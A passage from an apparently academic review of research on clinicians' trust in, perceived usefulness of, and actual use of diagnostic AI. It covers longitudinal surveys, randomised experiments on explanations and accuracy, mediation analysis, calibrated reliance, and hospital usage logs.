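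Putting these into the two equations gives a coefficient of −0.01 from trust to later usefulness and −0.25 from usefulness to later trust. With 70 students, neither differs clearly from zero, so the data support neither order. The first coefficient is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of trust on usefulness, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.27.

Strangely, a student's first rating of a website's usefulness barely predicted the same student's rating seven weeks later. Students may have had only weak opinions about sites they had hardly opened since the first session. Mistakes in matching the anonymous questionnaires would produce the same pattern, although the thesis does not report any.

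### A test that went against the assumed direction

Mou and Cohen (2018) applied a true cross-lagged model to trust and perceived risk, again with health websites, in *Illustrating the Use of Cross-Lagged Structural Equation Modelling to Examine Causal Ordering*. Researchers have usually assumed that trust lowers perceived risk. Mou's review lists 16 studies in which trust affects intention partly by reducing perceived risk, and only a few with the opposite order.

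According to the thesis, 703 first-year students completed the first survey, and 436 of them gave usable answers when surveyed again five weeks later. To measure risk, Mou asked the students whether a site might waste their time, give wrong information or fail to deliver what it promised. Mou measured trust in the organisation behind the site separately from trust in the site itself.

For each kind of trust, Mou compared a model with no cross-lagged paths to models with one or both. Adding the path from risk to later trust improved the fit significantly in both cases, but adding the path from trust to later risk did not. With both paths included, the coefficients were:

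| Kind of trust | Risk → later trust | Trust → later risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider | −0.092 | −0.093 (not significant) |
| In the website | −0.084 | 0.024 (not significant) |

Mou's conclusion that perceived risk causes trust, and not the reverse, is too strong for trust in the provider. The two coefficients, which Mou describes as standardised, are almost the same size, and only the first is significant, because its estimate is more precise. The results for trust in the website differ more clearly between the two directions, although Mou did not test whether that difference was significant.

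Both effects are small enough that stable differences between students could have produced them. A student who is generally wary of the internet might see more risk and have less trust both times. Two surveys are too few to fit the random-intercept model that could check this.

The study still shows why a second survey is useful. The first survey alone would have fitted the usual model, in which trust lowers perceived risk, and the second allowed researchers to find evidence against that model. The result also has some bearing on whether trust comes before usefulness, because a site that wastes time and gives wrong information is not useful. If the perceived risk of these problems does reduce later trust, beliefs about performance can come before trust.

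Mou also found that trust in the provider predicted later trust in the website (0.209) more strongly than trust in the website predicted later trust in the provider (0.086). In diagnostic AI, the equivalent would be trust in a manufacturer or hospital carrying over to its software.

### Clinicians before and after they use diagnostic AI

Researchers have also questioned clinicians before and after they tried diagnostic AI. In several of these studies, trust fell after people saw the system's output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers (who take X-rays) and radiography students rated their trust from 0 to 5 at the start, after each of three examinations with AI feedback, and at the end. The students' average fell from 4.1 to 3.5 during the examinations and was 3.4 at the end. The radiographers' average fell from 3.9 to 3.0 and ended at 3.2. Ten of the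 54 students and six of the 40 radiographers did not give a final rating, so the final averages could be too high if these people trusted the AI least.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine physicians each judge AI advice on 21 written cases. Trust declined slightly over the series. It was also lower when the advice was wrong, which suggests that the clinicians were responding at least partly to the quality of the advice.

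Interviews in hospitals give reasons for such declines. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists before and during the introduction of a system. At first the radiologists were cautiously willing to use it, and one trainee said it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". After using it, trainees complained of false positives, too much output and missed findings. The researchers concluded that trust fell because the AI did not perform as well as promised. These complaints concern usefulness as much as trust, so poor accuracy could have lowered both.

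*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) reports an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service. Beforehand, staff expected the software to be easy to use and fairly accurate. Afterwards, they all still felt confident about operating it, but three radiologists had no confidence at all in its ability to detect lung cancer. This is evidence that an easy interface is not enough to make software seem trustworthy, at least once users can judge its results.

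Other studies found more favourable changes. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a trial that randomised whether a diagnostic AI tool gave the first or the second opinion. The share of clinicians open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they had tried it, and at least 95% in each group then said they would use it in their daily work. Openness is closer to intention than to trust, and because both groups used the AI, the rise is a simple before-and-after comparison.

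Clinicians in Kenya who had access to a generative AI adviser described a slower change. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026) reports that they at first feared being replaced and doubted that the tool would add anything. Their trust grew as they received training and support from colleagues and as the tool improved. The researchers think this probably contributed to the rise in use. Greater use could equally have built trust, and the training and improvements could have increased both.

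Together, these studies suggest that clinicians revise their trust according to what they see the system do. This fits the usefulness-first order, as well as the view that observed accuracy drives trust and perceived usefulness. It is harder to reconcile with a strict sequence in which understanding alone produces trust.

### Surveys with only half of the comparison

Some surveys question people only before or only after a system is introduced. *AI in Fracture Detection* surveyed 92 physicians before a trial of software that finds fractures on X-rays. All four UTAUT beliefs predicted intention, performance expectancy most strongly. Physicians who had already used such software found it easier to use but did not differ significantly on the other beliefs. No follow-up survey of these physicians appears to have been published.

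*Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* reports a 2025 survey of 56 staff in Danish emergency departments that already used a fracture tool. Forty-eight were satisfied with it as decision support, but only 38 agreed that they trusted it to detect fractures correctly. Fifty-four felt more confident when the tool found a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it found nothing. Without earlier answers from the same staff, the survey cannot show whether satisfaction or trust came first.

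*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* also found that positive views of usefulness were more common than trust among 22 colonoscopists. Before they tried a polyp detection system, between 82% and 87% agreed with each of three favourable statements about AI, including that it would support their work. Only 50% trusted the system to detect polyps visible on the screen. The statements about AI were more general than the trust question, which may explain part of the gap.

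*Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (2023) asked staff after the fact how their views had changed. On a scale from −50 to +50, clinicians and radiologists both said their view of AI-based medical devices had improved by about 28 points on average. These figures rely on people's memory of their earlier views.

Repeated surveys of patients are even rarer. Kuppanda, Janda and Caffery (2026), in *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis*, reviewed 59 studies of patients' views, all cross-sectional. In 49 of these studies, the AI was hypothetical.

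### What a test of the order would need

None of these repeated studies of clinicians tests whether trust or perceived usefulness comes first. Longer studies of AI examine other questions. *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* (2026) followed users of generative AI outside health care. Their early trust predicted their intention, about 18 months later, to keep using it (coefficient 0.40), and explained about 15% of the variation in that intention. Early trust can therefore predict intention over that period, but a lasting liking for technology could produce the same result.

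The study that comes closest to examining comprehension is *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (2026), which surveyed 372 medical students three times. It used the older cross-lagged model to examine how AI literacy, critical thinking and participation in AI-assisted diagnosis were related. Scores were very stable, with coefficients of 0.59 to 0.74 between successive surveys. Some of that stability probably reflects lasting differences between students. Three surveys would have been enough to try the random-intercept version of the model.

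*How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation* (2026), an education study, surveyed the same students three times and analysed changes within each student. It examined whether trust in AI teaching assistants comes before the belief that the assistants are fair. The direction is disputed in education too, because earlier work found that perceived fairness predicts later trust. Research on diagnostic AI lacks a study like this one that surveys radiologists and measures perceived usefulness instead of fairness.

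That study would have to be much larger than the surveys of clinicians so far. If trust and usefulness correlate at 0.60 and each correlates with its own later value at 0.70, detecting a cross-lagged coefficient of 0.10 with 80% probability requires about 600 people who complete both surveys. At the dropout rate in Mou's larger study, researchers would need to recruit almost 1,000 clinicians, and more would drop out before a third survey.

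## Experiments with explanations and AI advice

In an experiment, researchers change the supposed cause and observe what happens. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns half of its radiologists to use software that explains its readings, and the other half to use the same software without explanations. If the first group comes to trust the software more, the explanations raised trust. Random assignment spreads technology enthusiasts across both groups, so a general enthusiasm for technology can't account for the difference.

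Researchers have tested some links in the sequence far more than others. Many experiments vary the software's explanations and measure trust, and a few vary its accuracy instead. No experiment on diagnostic AI appears to have changed clinicians' trust alone and then measured how useful they found the software. Researchers have tested even the first link, from understanding to trust, only indirectly, because they can control which explanations clinicians receive but not how much clinicians understand.

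### Four levels of explanation for breast scans

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to classify ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. Seventeen were radiologists and five were oncologists, and about 65% of the group had already used AI to help diagnose breast cancer. They judged ten images alone and then went through four rounds of ten images with AI advice, which became more detailed each time:

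- the suggested diagnosis only;
- the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three categories;
- the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image;
- the same, with separate markings for the areas where the AI had high and low confidence.

For each image, the clinicians rated how much they agreed with and trusted the suggestion. Those who disagreed gave their own diagnosis. The AI had been right about 81% of the time in testing, so some scepticism was appropriate.

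The table shows the averages for the diagnosis-only round and the changes from those averages in later rounds. Ratings are on five-point scales, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Measure | Diagnosis only | With probabilities | With tumour marked | With confidence areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.03 | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.15 |
| How understandable the advice was | 3.18 | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.46* |
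| Perceived accuracy of the AI | 3.04 | −0.32* | −0.04 | −0.25* |
| Agreement with the AI | 3.22 | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.15* |
| Clinicians' correct diagnoses | 73.6% | +0.5 points | −7.3 points* | −6.8 points* |

No level of explanation changed trust significantly. Judging by the published coefficients and p-values, any increase was probably no larger than about 0.2 points. Clinicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than without it in every round, but their accuracy fell by about seven points once the AI began marking tumours. In the last round they took roughly 55% longer per image than in the round in which the AI gave only a diagnosis.

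Every clinician completed the rounds in the same order, which weakens these comparisons. By the last round they had already judged 40 images, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, and practice could have hidden a larger decline. A harder set of images in the later rounds would also lower accuracy. Randomising the order would have spread these effects across all four levels.

The ratings of understandability matter even more for the first link, because the fuller explanations did not make the advice easier to understand, and the fullest made it harder. The experiment therefore shows that these explanations did not raise trust, but it can't show how understanding the AI better would affect clinicians' trust.

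Rezaeian and colleagues also report that trust was 0.75 to 0.94 points higher during the four rounds than before the experiment. The rise may reflect a change in the questions, which were about AI systems in oncology or radiology before the experiment and about the suggestion on the screen during it. People can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular suggestion that matches what they see.

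### Displayed confidence, stress and mental effort

A second paper by Rezaeian and colleagues, apparently on the same 28 clinicians, examines workload and the probabilities that the AI displayed. Mental demand hardly changed with the level of explanation. Stress rose by 0.39 points, from an average of 1.07, when the AI first marked tumours. The other two increases were not significant.

To study displayed confidence, the researchers split the images by whether the AI gave its diagnosis a probability of at least 90%. They compared both groups with the round that displayed no probabilities. Clinicians trusted low-confidence suggestions less (by 0.16 points), agreed with them less and took longer over them. They trusted high-confidence suggestions 0.10 points more, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.17), although the abstract describes the increase as substantial.

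The abstract also links high confidence to over-reliance and lower accuracy, but the figures behind this claim look wrong. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). The larger effect should not have a much higher p-value, because the model estimated the two effects with almost equal precision for every other outcome. The two p-values were probably swapped. If so, accuracy fell on the low-confidence images and barely changed on the high-confidence ones, and these results are not evidence of over-reliance.

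The AI's confidence also depended on the image. Blurred or unusual scans tend to lower both an AI's confidence and a clinician's, so the clinicians might have hesitated over the same images even without seeing the AI's probability. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same scan and diagnosis, and randomise whether the screen displayed 70% or 95%.

### Formats of explanation

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, dealt with the problem of order. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed 40 simulated patients with lung disease, using a prototype chatbot that suggested a diagnosis and explained it. The explanation took one of four forms, and the researchers varied the order of the conditions from one doctor to the next. The averages for trust, on a five-point scale, were:

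- text with the key evidence highlighted: 4.17
- decision tree: 4.05
- flowchart: 3.53
- table: 3.02

The format of the explanation did not significantly affect the share of correct diagnoses, which ranged from 95.5% to 97.3% and left little room for improvement. But it changed doctors' trust in the AI by more than a point, even though every format presented the same evidence.

Doctors found the decision tree the least demanding format but trusted the highlighted text slightly more, so better comprehension doesn't obviously explain their trust. Those who preferred the text said it was familiar from other chatbots and resembled how they normally read clinical notes. Because every condition included an explanation, the experiment can't show whether having one raises trust.

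### Reviews of the experiments

Larger collections of studies show more favourable results for explanations. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence. Trust rose in 24, results were mixed in seven, and one found no significant effect. In the remaining assessment, trust fell because the AI marked the wrong places on the images.

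This count gives a small study with a fixed order the same weight as a large randomised one, and it does not give an average effect size. Studies that found no effect may also be missing from the literature. The count is therefore compatible with the weak pooled correlation between explainability and trust in AI generally.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarizes a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust. Explanations that were confusing, demanding or badly matched to the task had no effect on trust or lowered it.

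A good explanation should produce some of this variation. The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. This agrees with Lee and See's theory and could help explain why the pooled correlation is weak.

### The GutGPT trial

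The trial of GutGPT, a chatbot from Yale University, is unusual because it combined random assignment with a full acceptance questionnaire. GutGPT supports the care of patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. It estimates risk and advises on treatment but does not name a disease, so it is similar to diagnostic AI but not strictly an example of it.

A machine learning model uses a patient's record to predict whether they will need hospital treatment, such as a blood transfusion, or die within 30 days. A dashboard shows this risk, graphs of what influences it, and sliders for changing the patient's details. GutGPT adds a language model so that clinicians can ask about the risk in ordinary words and get answers about treatment from clinical guidelines.

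*Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which doctors and medical students worked in teams of two to four in a simulated hospital room, with a mannequin as the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each team either the dashboard alone or the dashboard with GutGPT. In each of three cases, the team decided whether to discharge the patient, keep them for observation or admit them for treatment. Before and after the cases, participants rated their trust, their intention to use such systems and the UTAUT beliefs.

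The interim results, which preceded the full report in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, cover 55 participants, 24 of whom had GutGPT. Perceived ease of use rose especially in the GutGPT group. Trust and intention rose in both groups, but intention rose more among those who had only the dashboard. The researchers did not test for significance because the sample was still small, and cautioned that easier use may not lead to more trust or a stronger intention.

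In the model of online shopping, ease of use raised trust directly. If that were also true of clinical software, trust should have risen more in the chatbot group than in the dashboard group. The interim results show no clear sign of this, but they can't rule it out. They cover 55 participants, and *Human-Algorithmic Interaction* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024) gives the trial's target as 85 in each group. The researchers randomised whole teams, and teammates share the same experience, so the 55 participants provide less information than 55 people working separately would.

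A conference abstract, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding on Clinician Trust* (2024), suggests that using the AI system, with or without the chatbot, may improve acceptance. The trial can't test this because it had no group without the AI dashboard. Participants also took a short course on AI decision support between the two questionnaires, and the course alone could have improved their opinions.

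Rajashekar and colleagues interviewed 31 participants after the simulations. The most common reason for distrusting the chatbot was not knowing where its answers came from, and several people wanted citations. The researchers conclude that citations improve trust. This may well be right, but they did not randomise citations, so their conclusion relies on what participants said would affect their trust.

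The dashboard's graphs were meant to explain the risk model, but nine participants found them hard to interpret. One doctor compared them to "looking at the engine of a car that you just bought". A medical student, by contrast, trusted the dashboard's numbers more than the chatbot's words.

### Changing the AI's accuracy

Accuracy has had a larger and more consistent effect on trust than explanations have. Chu and colleagues also varied how often the chatbot's suggestions were wrong. Doctors gave the reliable version an average trust rating of 4.66 and the unreliable version 2.72. This gap is much larger than the 1.15-point gap between the most and least trusted formats.

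The published spread of these ratings is suspicious, because a mean of 4.66 with a standard deviation of 1.10 is possible on a scale from 1 to 5 only if almost every score was a 1 or a 5. The direction of the result is more credible than its exact size, since it agrees with the experiment in which 68 nurses and physicians trusted written advice less when it was wrong.

Doctors can lower their trust in response to an AI's errors only if they notice the errors. The doctors in the lung experiment evidently noticed them, because they still diagnosed 95.5% of cases correctly with the unreliable chatbot. When errors are harder to spot, people may need to find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine by Ahn and colleagues, in which such feedback raised trust and performance more reliably than explanations did.

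Clinicians may also fail to notice differences between very good systems. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to score and rank analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by language models and some by other physicians. The physicians saw models with higher medical benchmark scores as more capable, but each further gain in score made less difference. The models also differed in other ways, such as how they presented their reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy. Still, the results suggest that the latest improvements in diagnostic AI may affect clinicians' opinions less than earlier ones did.

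These results fit the view that people trust a tool because they have seen it work. They don't show whether people find a tool useful before they trust it, because Chu and colleagues did not measure perceived usefulness, and greater accuracy can raise both beliefs whichever comes first.

### Why random assignment stops at the first link

If researchers randomly assign radiologists to see explanations or not, and measure both trust and perceived usefulness, they can estimate how explanations affect each. They cannot use the random assignment alone to estimate how trust affects perceived usefulness, because they did not assign trust. Some radiologists in each group will trust the software more than others for reasons other than the explanations, and those reasons may also affect how useful they find it.

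An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Say that explanations raise trust by 0.40 standard deviations and do nothing for usefulness, and that trust has no effect on usefulness either. Within each group, however, trust and usefulness correlate at 0.50, because radiologists who have had good experiences with similar software rate both more highly. The usual mediation analysis gives these results:

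- from explanation to trust: 0.40
- from trust to usefulness, with the group held fixed: 0.50
- indirect effect of explanation on usefulness through trust: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20
- direct effect of explanation on usefulness: 0 − 0.20 = −0.20

When an experiment randomly assigns explanations, only their effect on trust comes from the random assignment. The link between trust and perceived usefulness is still a correlation, as it would be in a single survey. Researchers could therefore report that explanations make the software seem more useful by building trust, and that some unknown drawback cancels the benefit, even if neither effect exists. Guetz and Bidmon's experiment on rating websites, which found an indirect effect on intention and a total effect near zero, is open to the same doubt.

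Suppose that explanations raise trust by 0.40 and perceived usefulness by 0.20. Trust might have raised perceived usefulness, perceived usefulness might have raised trust, or the explanations might have raised each separately. Any of these could produce the same differences between the groups.

Researchers can choose between the accounts if they assume that explanations affect usefulness only through trust. The effect of trust on usefulness is then 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.50, whatever the correlation within the groups. Statisticians call this an instrumental variable estimate. The assumption is plausible for an explanation that only reassures people. It fails for a mark on a suspected tumour, because the mark also saves the clinician from searching the image.

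### Experiments that also change trust

A better design changes trust directly, for instance with a credible guarantee about how the manufacturer handles patients' data. One experiment could randomise explanations and measure trust, and another could randomise the guarantee and measure perceived usefulness.

Both changes can also go into the same experiment. Suppose researchers randomise explanations and, separately, the guarantee. These invented figures are the average ratings of usefulness on a seven-point scale:

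| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Guarantee | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The guarantee alone raises perceived usefulness by 0.4 points even though it doesn't improve the readings, so trust seems to affect perceived usefulness. Explanations also raise it by 0.4 points, but only when there is no guarantee. This would make sense if explanations also worked by raising trust and the guarantee had already raised trust as much as possible.

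The researchers should check this last condition by measuring trust. If trust were equally high in both guarantee groups but the group with explanations still found the software more useful, explanations would also have to work in some way other than by raising trust.

However, experimenters cannot set a person's trust directly, and whatever raises it may change other beliefs too. An endorsement from a professional body gives radiologists reason to think that they can depend on the software, but also that it probably works well, which is close to thinking that it is useful. Showing them one of its errors may likewise lower both trust and perceived usefulness. A data guarantee is less likely to change perceived usefulness, but it mainly affects trust in the company, which may have little to do with trust in the software's readings.

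Even when two experiments are sound, multiplying their average effects can give the wrong indirect effect if people respond differently. Suppose explanations raise trust by one point among junior radiologists and not at all among senior ones, while trust raises perceived usefulness by one point among seniors and not at all among juniors. If the groups are the same size, each average effect is 0.5, and multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.25. The actual indirect effect is zero in both groups, because explanations raise trust only among juniors, whose trust doesn't affect how useful they find the software. Researchers would have to look for both effects in the same kinds of people.

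### Stated trust and reliance

Even a correct account of how trust forms would not show how clinicians act on that trust. People can overrule a system they say they trust, or follow one they say they don't.

In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System*, Rong, Castner and colleagues (2022) measured stated trust and agreement with the AI among only five medical professionals. The participants looked at chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis and the findings behind it, such as fluid around the lung. Their stated trust was 3.2 out of 5, slightly above neutral, but they agreed with the AI's diagnosis in only 46.4% of cases. The researchers did not tell them that the AI's overall accuracy was about 74%.

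The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the trust questions covered more than trust. One of the five items was about wanting to use such a model in future work, which acceptance researchers would normally count as intention to use, and another was about whether the model was easy to use.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. A radiologist who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway agrees with the software without relying on it. To measure reliance, researchers can record her diagnosis before and after she sees the advice and count how often she changes it to match. Rong and colleagues call this measure the switch fraction.

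In the breast cancer experiment, trust and agreement correlated at 0.85. Clinicians gave both ratings for the same suggestion on the same screen after seeing the AI's answer, so the correlation may mainly show that people trust a suggestion when it matches their own opinion. Rezaeian and colleagues themselves interpret it as a sign that agreement helps form trust, whereas the usual assumption is that trust leads to reliance.

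Explanations can also increase reliance on AI without significantly affecting stated trust. Rezaeian and colleagues describe this result in an experiment by Wang and colleagues on sales forecasts, where explanations also improved decisions. A trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the increase in reliance.

### Calibrated trust

Relying more on AI advice improves diagnosis only when the advice is right and the clinician would otherwise have been wrong. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Calibrated trust should limit both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and what Rong and colleagues call self-reliance (ignoring correct advice).

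Suppose that a radiologist decides whether each of 100 films shows pneumonia. Alone, she is right on 75. The software is right on 80, and its errors have nothing to do with hers. The films then divide as follows:

- both are right on 60;
- only the software is right on 20;
- only the radiologist is right on 15;
- both are wrong on 5.

Her reliance on the software matters only for the 35 films on which they disagree. She gains a correct diagnosis each time she follows it on one of the 20 films where only the software is right, and loses one each time she follows it on one of the 15 where only she is right. If the software were right on only 60 films, it would correct her on at most 15 and could mislead her on 30. The table gives her expected number of correct diagnoses.

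| What she does when they disagree | Software right on 80 films | Software right on 60 films |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own diagnosis | 75 | 75 |
| Follows the software half of the time | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 79 | 63 |
| Follows it 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong | 88 | 81 |

If the clinician can't tell good advice from bad, trusting the software more helps only when it is more accurate than she is, and then only slightly. She makes 1.5 more correct diagnoses if she follows the better software 80% of the time instead of half the time. With the weaker software, the same increase in trust leads to 4.5 fewer correct diagnoses, and she would do better without the software.

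The radiologist benefits far more from being able to tell good advice from bad. In the last row, even the weaker software improves on her unaided score. With the better software, she follows the advice in 19 of the 35 disagreements (54%). That is hardly more often than in the second row, but she gets 88 films right instead of 77.5. The radiologists in these two rows would look almost the same in a survey of average trust.

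The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not reliably separate correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, and that wrong advice substantially reduced their performance. Their trust was more appropriate when groups were compared, since experienced clinicians, who usually perform better alone, trusted AI less than juniors, who have more to gain from it.

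Explanations could in principle help clinicians recognize incorrect advice by showing when the software has looked at the wrong part of a film. Another 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes an experiment that varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice than those who did not. This result is more informative than a rise in trust, because explanations that made clinicians accept all advice would not have produced it.

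The same review found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. Rong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bussone and colleagues in which fuller explanations of a diagnostic system raised both trust and over-reliance, while less detailed ones lowered trust and led people to rely on themselves.

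Few experiments collect enough data to show which of these happened. The 2025 version of the scoping review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, their decisions to accept or reject advice, and their performance. Without all three, a fall in accuracy like the one in the breast cancer experiment is hard to interpret. The marked tumours might have persuaded clinicians to accept wrong suggestions, or looked so unconvincing that clinicians rejected correct ones.

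## Use of diagnostic AI in hospitals and clinics

Researchers have tested the last link in the sequence, from the intention to use diagnostic AI to its actual, continued use, far less than the link from beliefs to intention. Of the 18 samples Dingel and colleagues pooled, only three, with 478 people in total, measured both intention and use. The two correlated at 0.75, or 0.85 after correction for unreliable measurement (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.00). At face value, the corrected figure means that intention accounts for 72% of the variation in use. Too few samples measured both facilitating conditions and use to test UTAUT's direct path between them.

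### Why reported use follows intention so closely

Acceptance surveys usually measure use through people's own reports, often collected in the same questionnaire as their intentions. Few people remember how often they opened a program last month, so they estimate, and those who like the software may estimate high. When one questionnaire covers past use and future intentions, the use it measures also comes before the intention that is supposed to lead to it. If a hospital builds the AI reading into a radiologist's screen, she starts seeing it every day and will probably then say that she intends to keep using it.

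Suppose that intention and real use correlate at 0.40. Suppose also that the use people report equals 0.6 times their real use plus 0.4 times their intention, plus random error, with all three on standardised scales. Reported use then correlates with intention at:

0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 = 0.64

Studies that measured intention before use found weaker correlations between the two, such as 0.35 in the 1989 test of TAM and 0.23 among the students who tried health websites. Neither study was about diagnostic AI, but both suggest that 0.85 is much too high an estimate of how well intentions predict later use.

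### How many clinicians use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), shows that 72% had brought at least one kind of AI into their practice, slightly less than double the 38% of 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that 81% use AI in their practices, more than double the 2023 figure. The full report describes this 81% as "any awareness or use", and it includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered, so 72% is the better figure to compare with 2023.

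Physicians mostly use AI for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), and 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Use is more common in specialties that read images. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a survey of 215 breast radiologists, of whom 47% had implemented AI for detecting cancer. Among users, 34.7% said it had reduced the number of women they recalled for further tests, whereas 59.3% of non-users expected such a reduction. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that survey respondents who have never used diagnostic AI may overestimate its usefulness. An intention to use it that depends on such expectations may not last.

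### Alerts for blood clots in an American health system

Computer logs do not depend on what users remember. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on CT scans. A large academic health system in the United States introduced it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The software processes every scan, so radiologists do not have to request the analysis. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image.

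The log recorded whether a radiologist moved the pointer over the preview. The median radiologist did so for 32% of alerts (interquartile range 21% to 45%). Radiologists probably noticed more alerts than this, because the alerts are visible without the pointer. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. The software therefore worked mainly as a check on a reading in progress, although its designers also meant it to get urgent scans read sooner.

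Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of cases when the AI had flagged one, and no clot in 97% of cases when it had not. But high agreement alone does not show that they relied on the AI. The group that examined the fewest previews (8%) agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings, the same share as the group that examined the most (45%). Another group, which examined 26%, agreed with 91%. The overall share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot also hardly changed, from 10.1% before the AI to 10.3% afterwards.

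Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. This could be because trust grows as people see a system work, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that radiologists may instead have become less critical, or that the hospitals' incentives may have encouraged them to agree. The mix of sites and radiologists also changed during the rollout. The data came from hospital records, the software company and national registries, none of which measured trust.

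Differences between radiologists persisted. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's positive findings, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. Some of this spread is probably chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and the AI flagged about a tenth of them, or roughly seven a year, so two or three rejections make a large difference to a person's rate. Women rejected 12% of positive findings and men 18%, and years of experience made no clear difference.

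### Voluntary use in German breast screening

Breast screening in Germany provides a better test of individual choice. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites with the same AI system. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose either the AI-supported viewer or the ordinary software.

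Between July 2021 and February 2023, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the 461,818 women (56%), and both used it for 107,769. Radiologists chose the AI viewer for about 40% of individual readings.

Individual radiologists typically used the AI for some examinations and not for others, which a stable belief such as general trust in AI cannot explain. The type of case may have mattered. The AI classed as normal 59% of the examinations that radiologists read with its support, compared with 53% of the rest. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. The convenience of the viewer for routine cases could therefore have affected use as much as opinions about AI did.

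The German system also recorded radiologists' reliance on the AI more directly than the American one. If a radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, an alert appears and the radiologist must accept or reject its suggestion. Accepting it means changing the initial judgment. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 breast cancer diagnoses.

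### Routine exposure with little trust

Some clinicians work with diagnostic AI every day without trusting it. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national network in the United States. Software that looks for bleeding inside the skull was part of their routine work. These are the shares who agreed with each statement:

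- they trust the AI when it agrees with their own interpretation: 50.8%
- they trust it when it conflicts with their first impression: 3.1%
- its false alarms are rare enough to be acceptable: 18.5%
- it has reduced their reading time: 10.8%
- they would recommend continuing to use it: 29.2%

If radiologists trust the software only when it agrees with them, that trust cannot improve a diagnosis, although it may reassure them. One respondent wrote, "Please remove AI completely." The researchers did not log how often the software was used, so some of these radiologists may have ignored it most of the time. It was still present in their work, and a hospital would usually count them as users.

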